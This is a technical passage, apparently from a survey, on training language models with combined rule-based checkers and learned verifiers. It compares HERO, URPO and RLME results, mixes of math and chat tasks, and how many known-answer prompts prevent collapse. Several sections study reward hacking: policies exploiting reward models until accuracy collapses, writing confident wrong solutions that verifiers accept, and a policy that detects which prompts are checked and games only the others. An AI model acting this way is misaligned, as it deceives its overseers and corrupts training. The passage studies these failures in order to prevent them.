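Here m = (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min + ε), where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest learned scores in the same set, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The value of m runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer to almost 1 for the highest. With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges do not overlap as long as α + β is less than 1.

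The table compares this reward with an equally weighted sum of the checker's score and the learned score. The checker is right about all four answers, but the learned verifier gives its highest score to a wrong one.

| Answer | Checker's verdict | Learned score | Plain sum | Stratified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 5 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| B | Right | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| C | Wrong | 7 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
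| D | Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

Under the plain sum, C gets the highest reward. The average reward is 2.125, so GRPO gives C an advantage of +1.375 and B an advantage of −0.625, before any division by the standard deviation. The policy becomes more likely to write C, which is wrong, and less likely to write B, which is right. Under the stratified reward, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.55 for A, +0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −0.55 for D.

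The ranges keep right answers ranked above wrong ones only if the checker is correct. If C were a right answer in a format that the checker couldn't parse, the stratified reward would still push the policy away from it, although a little less strongly than from D. If the checker accepted a wrong answer, that answer would earn at least 0.95. In a group with both accepted and rejected answers, HERO therefore keeps nearly all of the checker's errors of both kinds, and the learned verifier's errors only change the order within each set.

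Tao and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, but the formula would offer some protection against drift in co-training. If the verifier became more lenient and added 3 points to every score, or if all its scores doubled, the stratified rewards wouldn't change. In a weighted sum, the extra 3 points would cancel out under GRPO, but doubling the scores would double the influence of the learned part. In the design where the checker decides first, a more lenient verifier would accept more wrong answers.

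### Groups in which every answer gets the same verdict

If the checker rejects all eight answers to a problem, its verdicts alone provide no training signal for GRPO. HERO still spreads the answers' rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, so the learned score alone determines which answers the policy moves toward. This can help if some of the answers are right but unparsable, or closer to right than others. But the policy can also exploit the reward model on these problems, since the checker does nothing to prevent it.

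The strength of this effect depends on whether GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without this division, every advantage in such a group is smaller than 0.1. Dividing makes the advantages as large as those from ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, so the narrow range no longer limits the reward model's influence.

HERO also gives more weight to some problems than to others. It multiplies all the rewards for a problem by

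w = w_min + (w_max − w_min)/(1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the learned scores for that problem and σ̄ is its running average over the training run. With w_min at 0.5, w_max at 2 and k at 5, a problem with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. If the spread is half a point above average, the weight is about 1.89, and if it is half a point below, about 0.61. Tao and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign that the problem is challenging and informative. But a wide spread could also mean that the reward model is erratic on that problem.

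Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this weight, because multiplying every reward in a group by w also multiplies their standard deviation by w. So the weighting can work only if GRPO skips the division or applies the weight to the advantages afterwards. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", although their formula multiplies the reward.

*VeriGate* (2026) separates the checker and the learned score more strictly. When the checker accepts some answers and rejects others, the policy learns from the checker's verdicts alone. When the checker rejects every answer, the method switches to a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The advantage for step j of answer i is then

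(cᵢⱼ − c̄)/σ(c),

where cᵢⱼ is a score based on the process reward model, and c̄ and σ(c) are the average and standard deviation of these scores. The learned scores can't affect a group with mixed verdicts at all. But since the formula divides by the standard deviation, they have full influence when the checker rejects everything.

### How HERO compared with either reward alone

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it with eight answers per problem. Their fixed reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which specializes in math.

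They chose it after testing several verifiers on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed 32% of the right ones. When any score of 1 or more counted as acceptance, the reward model missed only 8% of the right answers but accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

One training set had 2,000 problems for which a generated solution had passed the checker. Another had 2,000 for which the solution had failed, and a third had 1,000 of each. The researchers call the problems with failed solutions "hard to verify", but a solution can also fail because it is wrong, so some of these problems are probably just hard to solve. The table gives average scores on four tests with easily checked answers and on two tests where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

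| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | None | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Passed the checker | Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Passed the checker | Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Passed the checker | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Failed the checker | Reward model only | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Failed the checker | Checker only | 47.4% | 54.2% |
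| Failed the checker | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | Reward model only | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| Half of each | Checker only | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Half of each | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO scored highest in every comparison. Its lead over the better of the two single rewards was largest on the problems that had passed the checker (3.7 and 9.2 points) and smallest on those that had failed (1.7 and 2.3 points). On the failed problems, the checker often rejected every answer, so it gave HERO little guidance. The reward-model-only baseline has identical scores for failed and mixed problems on all four easy-to-check tests, possibly because of a copying error.

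HERO again had the highest averages throughout with a second policy, OctoThinker-8B, which was much weaker at the start. It beat the better single reward by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

Some of HERO's advantage on hard-to-check tests may come simply from a judge that can handle different answer formats. When a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model served as a yes-or-no verifier for the problems that had passed the checker, the policy scored 62.5% on those tests, closer to HERO's 66.3% than to the checker's 57.1%.

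Training with the reward model alone could also end in collapse. On the problems that had failed the checker, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150. The scores in the table presumably come from before the collapse. Training on the mixed set also collapsed. Half of its problems had known answers, but they gave no protection because the reward didn't use those answers. Training with the same reward model on the problems that had passed the checker did not collapse.

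### Which parts of HERO mattered

Tao and colleagues tested variants of HERO on the problems that passed the checker. The right-hand column shows results on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests.

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum, checker's weight 0.1 | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted sum, checker's weight 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
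| Weighted sum, checker's weight 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO, learned scores for neither set | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| HERO, learned scores for accepted answers only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| HERO, learned scores for rejected answers only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| HERO without problem weighting | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO with ranges of ±0.1 | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| HERO with ranges of ±0.2 | 59.4% | 68.6% |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8% | 71.4% |
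| Full HERO (ranges of ±0.05) | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best weighted sum scored only 0.4 points higher than the checker alone, so adding the reward model's score helped very little without the ranges. Full HERO gained 12.2 points over the checker on HardVerify-Math, or about 30 of its 250 problems. The differences between HERO variants are less certain, because each model answered every problem in that test once and chance alone could easily move a score by 3 points. Problem weighting gained 3.8 points, or about ten problems.

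Learned scores helped more for rejected answers than for accepted ones. Tao and colleagues explain that wrong answers contain many different errors, so ranking them gives the policy more to learn from. Another likely reason is that some rejected answers are correct, and the learned score can rank these above the other rejected answers.

The best width for the ranges depended on the problems. On the mixed training set, ranges of ±0.1 led to 71.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 68.8% for ±0.05. Checks fail more often on the mixed set, so the policy may need more help from the learned score. A reward model ten times as large made little difference.

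In an earlier version of the paper, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured how well the reward model separated accepted from rejected answers during one training step. For each problem, they calculated the probability that a random accepted answer scored higher than a random rejected one. The median was 0.92, but about one problem in seven was close to chance. However, HERO uses the learned score only to rank answers with the same verdict, and a reward model that is good at separating right from wrong answers could still be poor at ranking two wrong ones.

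### Answers that the checker can't read

The checker limits the reward only when it can grade the answer. Suppose a developer applied these formulas to essays, which no checker can grade, and set c to 0 for all of them. The checker-first reward would become v, and the weighted sum would become (1 − w)s. HERO would put all the essays in the rejected set and rank them by learned score. *VeriGate* would rely entirely on its process reward model. In each case the policy would train only on a learned judgement, with all its weaknesses.

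Even if a program can check part of an open-ended task, such as the length of an article, a policy could pass every check and still earn undeserved reward for the rest. *What Broke & Why* recommends making a task checkable whenever possible, because flattery doesn't affect a program, but concedes that this is mostly impossible for open-ended helpfulness. For open-ended prompts, developers can use a learned reward alone and keep exact rewards for other prompts in the same training run.

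## Mixing checkable and open-ended tasks in one training run

A batch can hold both math problems and requests for advice, as long as the training code applies the right reward to each prompt. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a recipe that scores math answers as right or wrong, programs by the fraction of their tests they pass, and other tasks by their own criteria for correctness or following instructions.

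A mixture of checkable and open-ended tasks always trains the policy on known answers, but unless some of the data also carry labels for judgements, it doesn't teach the verifier to judge. Developers therefore have to decide which role each kind of prompt trains, how many prompts of each kind to include, and when to include them.

### URPO's three kinds of prompt

URPO, the shared-weight design by Lu and colleagues, trains one model on three kinds of data:

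- **Reasoning problems:** The model answers, and a program checks the answer. The pool contains about 105,000 math problems and 14,000 coding problems.
- **Ranked preference data:** The model reads a question with several existing answers and scores each one. Its reward depends on how well the resulting order matches a trusted ranking, which comes from people or other AI models.
- **Open-ended prompts:** The model writes eight answers, then reads all eight in one prompt and scores them. These scores become the answers' rewards. The pool contains 180,000 prompts.

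GRPO trains the model on reasoning problems, open-ended prompts and preference data, with 256 prompts per batch, eight samples per prompt and no KL penalty. For reasoning problems and open-ended prompts, the samples are eight answers. For preference data, they are eight judgements of the same set of answers, so the model is rewarded for judging well only on this data. The model also judges answers to open-ended prompts, but nothing outside the model checks those judgements.

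The training mix leaves out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps. This warm-up lets the model practise judging against trusted rankings before its own scores are used as rewards. The preference data stay in the mix afterwards, so the judge still gets outside labels. Lu and colleagues didn't report a run without the warm-up, so its effect is unknown.

### Kendall's tau as a reward for judging

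The reward for judging is Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. For N answers it is

τ = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ sign[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)],

where the sum covers every pair of answers, sᵢ is the model's score for answer i, and gᵢ is higher for answers that the trusted ranking places higher. A pair contributes +1 if the model puts it in the right order, −1 if it reverses the order and 0 if it gives both answers the same score. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs.

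Suppose the trusted ranking places A above B and B above C. Three answers make three pairs, so the reward is the sum of the pairs' contributions divided by 3.

| Scores for A, B and C | Pairs in the right order | Reversed pairs | Tied pairs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 9, 4, 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 7, 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

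Uniform leniency doesn't affect this reward, just as it doesn't affect the pairwise loss, and under GRPO it doesn't help the model on open-ended prompts either. The remaining danger is a bias toward some kinds of answer, such as long ones. If the model scores long answers higher, it learns to write them, and only the trusted rankings can correct the bias.

### What happens when one kind of data is missing

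Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with different ratios of the three kinds of data. In the table, AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The math score is the average of six tests. RewardBench measures how often a judge prefers the better of two answers. A dash means the researchers reported no score.

| Preferences : reasoning : open-ended | Share of math and code | AlpacaEval | Math | RewardBench |
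|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 41.61% | 24.73% | 57.22% |
| 0:1:1 | 50% | – | – | 62.39% |
| 1:0:1 | 0% | 43.11% | 28.58% | 84.70% |
| 1:1:0 | 50% | 31.43% | 35.03% | 85.15% |
| 2:1:0 | 33% | – | – | 85.31% |
| 1:2:1 | 50% | 42.61% | 35.09% | – |
| 1:1:1 | 33% | 44.84% | 35.66% | – |
| 2:1:1 | 25% | 42.86% | 34.87% | – |
| 3:1:1 | 20% | 42.11% | 35.77% | – |

The model trained without preference data (0:1:1) remained a poor judge, although half of its training data had known answers. It scored 62.39% on RewardBench, about 5 points above the untrained model and 22 points below the model trained on preference data but no math or code (1:0:1). Using known answers only to grade the model's solutions therefore did not produce a good verifier, even though the model and verifier shared weights.

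Lu and colleagues conclude that human preference data seem essential for teaching a base model to judge. Their result supports a slightly broader conclusion, that the model needs trusted labels for its judgements. Math problems can also provide these labels. A ranking prompt could show one right and one wrong solution to a problem and use the checker to determine the correct order, much as SPARK's exercises do. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

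They also argue that math makes the model a better judge, because the 1:1:0 mixture scored 85.15% and a separate judge trained only on preference data scored 83.55%. Almost all of that gain came from one of RewardBench's four categories, difficult chat questions, where the score rose from 63.82% to 73.68%. Adding open-ended prompts instead of math also raised that score, to 71.71%, so math may not have been the cause. In the reasoning category, the 1:1:0 mixture scored lower than the separate judge, 84.88% to 86.84%.

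The 85.15% also comes from a model that never trained on its own scores, because the 1:1:0 mixture has no open-ended prompts. There is no RewardBench score for the 1:1:1 mixture, which had the best AlpacaEval result. The 1:0:1 model did train on its own scores and still judged well, which suggests that the preference labels kept its judgements accurate. But one measurement at the end of a run can't show whether the judge drifted during training.

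The exact ratio seemed to matter little for answer quality, as long as all three kinds of data were present. As the share of math and code varied between 20% and 50%, math scores stayed within one point and AlpacaEval scores within three, differences that could largely be due to chance. Leaving out a kind of data had much larger effects. Without open-ended prompts, the AlpacaEval score fell to 31.43%, 10 points below the untrained model. Without reasoning problems, the math average was 7 points lower than with the 1:1:1 mixture. Accuracy on the easy problems of GSM8K fell from 82.71% before training to 72.63%, although accuracy on AIME, a hard high-school competition, rose from 2.08% to 12.50%.

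When a frozen judge trained on the same preference data scored the open-ended answers, the policy reached 42.24% on AlpacaEval and 32.66% on math, 2.6 and 3.0 points below URPO's 1:1:1 model. With three other starting models, URPO led the frozen-judge policies by 2.5 to 5.3 points on AlpacaEval but by at most 1 point on math. These gains may come from a judge that keeps improving or from extra practice in comparing answers, which the frozen-judge policies did not get.

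### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Rewards from different sources often have different ranges, and a task with a wide range can outweigh the others. Suppose a math problem has rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, and a chat prompt has reward-model scores of 12, 8, 8 and 12. After GRPO subtracts each prompt's average, the advantages are ±0.5 for the math answers and ±2 for the chat answers. Other things being equal, the chat prompt pushes the policy four times as hard, only because its scores have a wider range.

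Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages ±1 for both prompts. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this division to train one model on math, code, factual questions and creative writing. But as with HERO, the division also magnifies small differences, so chat scores of 8.01, 8.00, 8.00 and 8.01 would produce advantages of ±1.

Training on preference pairs avoids the problem of scale. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an online version of DPO, which generates fresh answers throughout training. For each chat prompt, they paired the answers with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. For each math problem, they paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. DPO uses only which answer in a pair is better, so the size of the reward-model scores doesn't matter.

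Yin and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization with one answer per prompt, so they could not normalize rewards within a group of answers. In their runs with both kinds of reward, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale of 0 to 1. A gap of 10 points between two chat answers then counts as 0.5, half the difference between a right and a wrong math answer. Changing the divisor is therefore another way to set the balance between the tasks.

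### Why one task can still dominate

Even with rewards on a common scale, the proportions that a developer plans may differ from those in the actual update. A math problem contributes nothing under GRPO if all its answers are right or all are wrong, whereas a reward model's fine-grained scores for chat answers are rarely identical. If s is the planned share of math, and u and v are the shares of math and chat prompts whose rewards are not all equal, then math's share of the prompts that contribute is

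su/(su + (1 − s)v).

Suppose half the prompts are math and all the chat prompts contribute. If 44% of the math groups have equal rewards, as Bay and Yearick estimated for Big-Math, u is 0.56 and math's effective share is 36%. If the policy later solves most problems every time and u falls to 0.2, the share drops to 17%. The known answers can therefore influence the policy less as a run continues, even if the planned mixture stays the same.

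Lanchantin and colleagues allowed for this by using 100,000 math prompts and 50,000 chat prompts, because their method skipped the roughly half of math prompts that didn't have both a right and a wrong answer. With u at 0.5 and v at 1, a planned math share of two-thirds gives an effective share of one half.

A fixed correction goes out of date as the policy improves. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, instead adjusted the sampling during training to keep the planned proportions of tasks among prompts with unequal rewards. They point out that discarding prompts with tied rewards and drawing replacements doesn't do this, because it overrepresents tasks with fewer ties.

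They also gave more weight to tasks with low rewards and little recent improvement. The combined method raised accuracy on the weakest task by 16 to 28 points over ordinary GRPO. All their tasks had checkable answers, so a reward of 0.6 on one was roughly comparable to 0.6 on another. Extending this weighting to chat would be harder, since a low score from a reward model may only reflect that model's tendency to give low scores.

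Tasks can also differ in how strongly each prompt changes the weights. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled four checkable tasks equally and measured the gradient from each, which determines how much the task changes the weights. The squared size of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for code as for competition math. In a second mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder math. Since the square root of 33 is about 5.7, this is like training on arithmetic with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

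These large gradients did not mean the model was learning more. Code had among the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic stopped improving early. Differences in advantage, reward or answer length didn't explain the imbalance. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 1.5 points on the four tasks and 3.7 points on the math mixture. They did not test open-ended tasks, so their results don't show whether math or chat would dominate a mixed run. Developers would have to measure the gradients from each to find out.

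### Training on half math and half chat

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math prompts, chat prompts or an equal mix of the two. Each run used 5,000 prompts and lasted 60 iterations of 1,024 answers. The frozen reward model could score both math and chat answers but had no access to the reference answers.

| Training prompts | Reward for math | Reward for chat | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
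|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math | Checker | – | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math | Reward model | – | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half math, half chat | Checker | Reward model | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model | Reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | – | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

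In the mixed runs, replacing the reward model with the checker on the math half raised scores by 2.4 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on AIME. It lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged. Scores also rose by 3 points on one coding benchmark and fell by 1.8 on a set of olympiad problems.

The gains in math may be due to chance. Yin and colleagues repeated the run that used the reward model for both halves, and the repeat scored 80.6% on MATH500 and 14.4% on AIME, about the same as the run with the checker. The repeat scored 52.5% on AlpacaEval, so the loss there looks less likely to be due to chance.

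The scaling of the chat scores, rather than the checker, may have caused that loss. When the reward model scored both halves, math and chat were on the same scale, but in the run with the checker, the researchers divided the chat scores by 20. The smaller rewards may have given the chat prompts less influence in that run, which would lower the AlpacaEval score however good the checker's verdicts were. A run with a different divisor could separate the two explanations.

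This study shows that a policy can learn from both kinds of reward in one run without losing its gains in math, but it provides little evidence about drift. The reward model's parameters were fixed, so the known answers could not correct it. Its judgements could still have become less accurate as the policy's answers changed, but Yin and colleagues didn't track this against outside labels. Even the run on chat alone improved in math and did not collapse, so there was no visible failure for known answers to prevent. The runs may also have been too short for a failure to appear. In Cooper's experiment with a frozen verifier, the collapse began only after about 120 steps, although the two studies' steps are not directly comparable.

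Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same with Qwen2.5-3B-Base in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. Training on 10,000 math problems gave averages of 51.9% on math tests and 22.6 on open-ended benchmarks. Replacing 5,000 of the math problems with open-ended prompts left the math average at 51.9% and raised the open-ended average to 30.7, close to the 31.1 from training on 10,000 open-ended prompts alone.

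For the open-ended half, Jiang and colleagues scored answers during training with keywords and small programs instead of a learned verifier. Before training, a language model extracted the keywords from reference answers and wrote the programs, which check style, such as length and formatting. The content reward is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that the answer and the reference share in the same order, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference mentions Paris, Rome and Vienna and an answer mentions only Paris and Vienna, the reward is 2/3. When the reward counted the keywords present and ignored their order, the policy wrote very long answers that contained as many keywords as possible.

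This kind of reward can't drift, because its keywords and programs stay fixed, but it measures resemblance to a reference rather than quality. When a frozen reward model scored the open-ended half instead, the averages were 50.4% on math and 28.2 on the open-ended benchmarks. The difference in math is small enough to be due to chance.

### Which tasks should come first

A developer can also train on one kind of task and then the other. Lanchantin and colleagues compared both orders against training on mixed batches. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a frozen reward model for chat.

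| Training | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8% |
| Math only | 58.7% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| Math, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2% |
| Chat, then math | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Both in every batch | 57.3% | 57.1% |

Training on math first and chat second left the model well below its starting math score. The reverse order preserved most of the gains in math and also gave the highest Arena-Hard score. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that correctness helps on Arena-Hard because some of its prompts involve math and code. Mixing the two tasks within batches gave the best math score of the three combined runs and beat chat-only training on Arena-Hard by 6.7 points.

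Training on chat last did no such damage in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. Math followed by chat gave 83.2% on MATH500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval, while the reverse order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. Both orders reached about 80% on Arena-Hard. All of these scores except the 80.4% on MATH500 were higher than those of the mixed run with the same two rewards, but each sequence had twice as much training because it ran two full stages.

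The studies probably disagree because chat training affected math differently in each. Training on chat alone raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points in Yin and colleagues' study and lowered them by 12.4 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' study. The cause of this difference is unclear because the studies used different starting models, reward models, algorithms and lengths of training. A developer could use a short run on chat alone to check whether it is safe to leave chat until the end.

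Li and colleagues used such single-task runs to choose the order of tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of their four tasks separately, measured how performance on the others changed, and started with the tasks that later training would harm least. The resulting order was code, math, factual questions and creative writing. A language-model judge provided the reward for creative writing, and the rewards for the other three tasks came from checks against known answers.

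| Training | Math | Factual questions | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 41.5% | 29.6% | 74.2% |
| All tasks mixed | 54.8% | 48.8% | 32.1% | 83.0% |
| One task at a time, in the planned order | 60.4% | 52.2% | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The planned order did better in every column, and mixed training did not improve math at all. However, more than half of the 5.6-point difference in math comes from one small competition test, on which the two models scored 70% and 51%.

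Li and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's word choices are. Training on math and code lowered entropy on every task, while training on creative writing raised it. To imitate these effects, they changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words during training. At a higher temperature, accuracy on factual questions after training was 13.9% instead of 51.4%. At a much lower temperature, the writing score rose from 78.3% to 82.5%. This supports training on writing last, when the earlier tasks have already lowered the model's entropy.

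*DeepSeek-R1* is an early large-scale example of leaving open-ended tasks until late in training. It used preference rewards in the last 400 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek summed the rule-based rewards, the reward-model scores and a bonus for staying in one language. Over the whole stage, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME changed little, from 78.1% to 79.8%. The short schedule gave the policy less time to exploit the reward models but did not make them more accurate.

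Finishing all the math before starting open-ended tasks suits a frozen verifier better than one that trains alongside the policy. A co-trained verifier would receive no new known-answer labels during the open-ended stage, when the policy depends most on its judgement. Replaying the policy's earlier math answers would help only partly, because they would be out of date. URPO's warm-up also delays the open-ended prompts, but it avoids this problem by keeping the trusted rankings and known answers in the mix after those prompts are added.

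## How small a share of known answers can prevent collapse

URPO's full mixtures contained 20% to 50% math and code. A much smaller share of prompts with known answers, perhaps as little as 1%, may be enough to stop a self-judged run from collapsing. The share needed depends on the size of the rewards, how the algorithm scales them, and whether the policy can distinguish prompts with known answers from the others.

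### A self-judged run that collapsed late

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a method they call RLME to train Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without the answers. The policy wrote six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its current weights, then received the problem, a solution and the final answer extracted from it, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model would reply "Yes", so it can't exceed zero but has no lower limit. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.01 give rewards of −0.05, −0.69 and −4.6.

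At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to that of a matching run that checked solutions against known answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty phrases about the "only logical conclusion". In one example, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is 3. The policy gave the answer 12 before doing any work, wrote that the order already came to $18, and then calculated 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

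Sharing weights was probably not the main cause. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing one, and with two other frozen verifiers, accuracy also peaked and then declined.

Adding verifiers didn't prevent collapse either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the policy itself and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the verifiers accepted. Zhou's panel of judges from three model families had the same weakness.

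### Showing the verifier the answer on 1% or 10% of prompts

Rentschler and Roberts then added the correct answer to the verifier's prompt for a small fraction of the training problems. When 10% of the prompts included the answer, accuracy stayed stable during the extended training. With 1%, it declined slightly but didn't collapse. The policy never received these answers, and all the problems came from the same dataset, so it had no obvious way to tell when the verifier had the correct answer.

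The verifier received the known answers as information, but no update rewarded it for a correct verdict. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the few known answers anchor the verifier's notion of correctness, which could happen indirectly through the shared weights. A simpler explanation is that deceptive solutions lost so much reward on the prompts with known answers that they no longer increased reward overall. Repeating the experiment with a frozen verifier would help separate the two explanations, because a frozen verifier's notion of correctness can't change.

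The evidence is also limited to one 4-billion-parameter model and one dataset of short problems with whole-number answers. The policy had learned to solve most of these problems before the collapse began.

### A simple model of the threshold

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how 1% could be enough. Suppose the policy can use a trick, such as asserting an answer confidently without working it out. On an unanchored prompt, the trick earns g more reward than an honest attempt. On an anchored prompt, the verifier can see that the answer is wrong, so the trick earns L less. If a share a of the prompts is anchored, the trick changes the average reward by

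(1 − a)g − aL,

which is positive only if a is less than g/(g + L). Above that share, the trick stops paying.

With RLME's reward, g could easily be small and L large. If the verifier gives an honest solution a 95% probability of being correct and the trick nearly 100%, g is about 0.05. If the probability on an anchored prompt falls from nearly 100% to 0.7%, L is about 5. The threshold is then 0.05/5.05, or about 1%.

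| Situation | g | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability reward, trick always gives a wrong answer | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |
| Same reward, trick spoils one right answer in ten | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Same reward, verifier gives honest solutions only 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 12% |
| Reward equal to the probability itself | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

The last row shows why the logarithm matters. If the reward is a probability or an ordinary right-or-wrong score, the trick loses at most 1 point on an anchored prompt, so developers need more anchored prompts to offset the same gain.

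The loss also depends on the reward an honest attempt would have received. If the policy can't solve an anchored problem, an honest attempt also gets a wrong answer, so the policy loses nothing by using the trick. Known answers to problems that are far too hard for the policy therefore don't discourage the trick. If the policy can solve only one anchored problem in ten, the average loss falls from about 5 to 0.5, and the threshold rises from 1% to 9%, as in the second row.

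Developers can make up for a small share by giving each anchored prompt more weight. If it counts w times as much as an unanchored one, the threshold becomes g/(g + wL). But the update then depends heavily on a few examples. Even without extra weight, a 1% share makes the updates uneven. With 64 prompts per step, about 53% of steps (0.99⁶⁴) would contain no anchored prompt. Each of those steps would push the policy toward the trick, and the remaining steps would have to reverse that push.

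Moya and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed verifier, correcting the policy with audits of its accepted answers reduces accepted errors only if the correction is stronger than the verifier's pressure toward those errors. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

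The final policy's answers were 97.2% correct with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% correct with audits of a random quarter, the smallest share tested. The method also adjusts each correction so that, in theory, it doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers. In a simpler experiment without this adjustment, the correction at first made both correct answers and errors less common.

### How dividing by the standard deviation raises the threshold

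Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group's average reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. The original GRPO also divides by it, which removes much of the difference between a small gain and a large loss.

Suppose half of the answers in every group use the trick, and nothing else affects the reward. The rewards for the two kinds of answer differ by 0.05 on an unanchored prompt and by 5 on an anchored one. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. The trick gains as much on each unanchored prompt as it loses on each anchored one, so the threshold rises from 1% to 50%.

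Rewards within a group also vary for other reasons, which limits this effect. Suppose this other variation alone has a standard deviation of 0.2. On an unanchored prompt, the total standard deviation is √(0.025² + 0.2²), or about 0.202, and dividing by it turns the gap of 0.05 into about 0.25. On an anchored prompt, the total is √(2.5² + 0.2²), or about 2.51, and the gap of 5 becomes about 2. The threshold is then 0.25/2.25, or about 11%. A share that prevents collapse without the division could therefore be far too small with it. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this.

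### When the policy can tell which prompts are anchored

In the model, the policy uses the trick equally often on both kinds of prompt. But if the policy can recognize the anchored prompts, it can solve those without the trick and use the trick everywhere else. The average reward then rises by (1 − a)g with no offsetting loss, so the trick increases reward at any anchored share below 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this.

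The protection also weakens if the policy can recognize some of the anchored prompts. If it mistakes only a share m of them for unanchored ones, the threshold rises to g/(g + mL). With g at 0.05, L at 5 and m at 0.1, the threshold is 9% instead of 1%.

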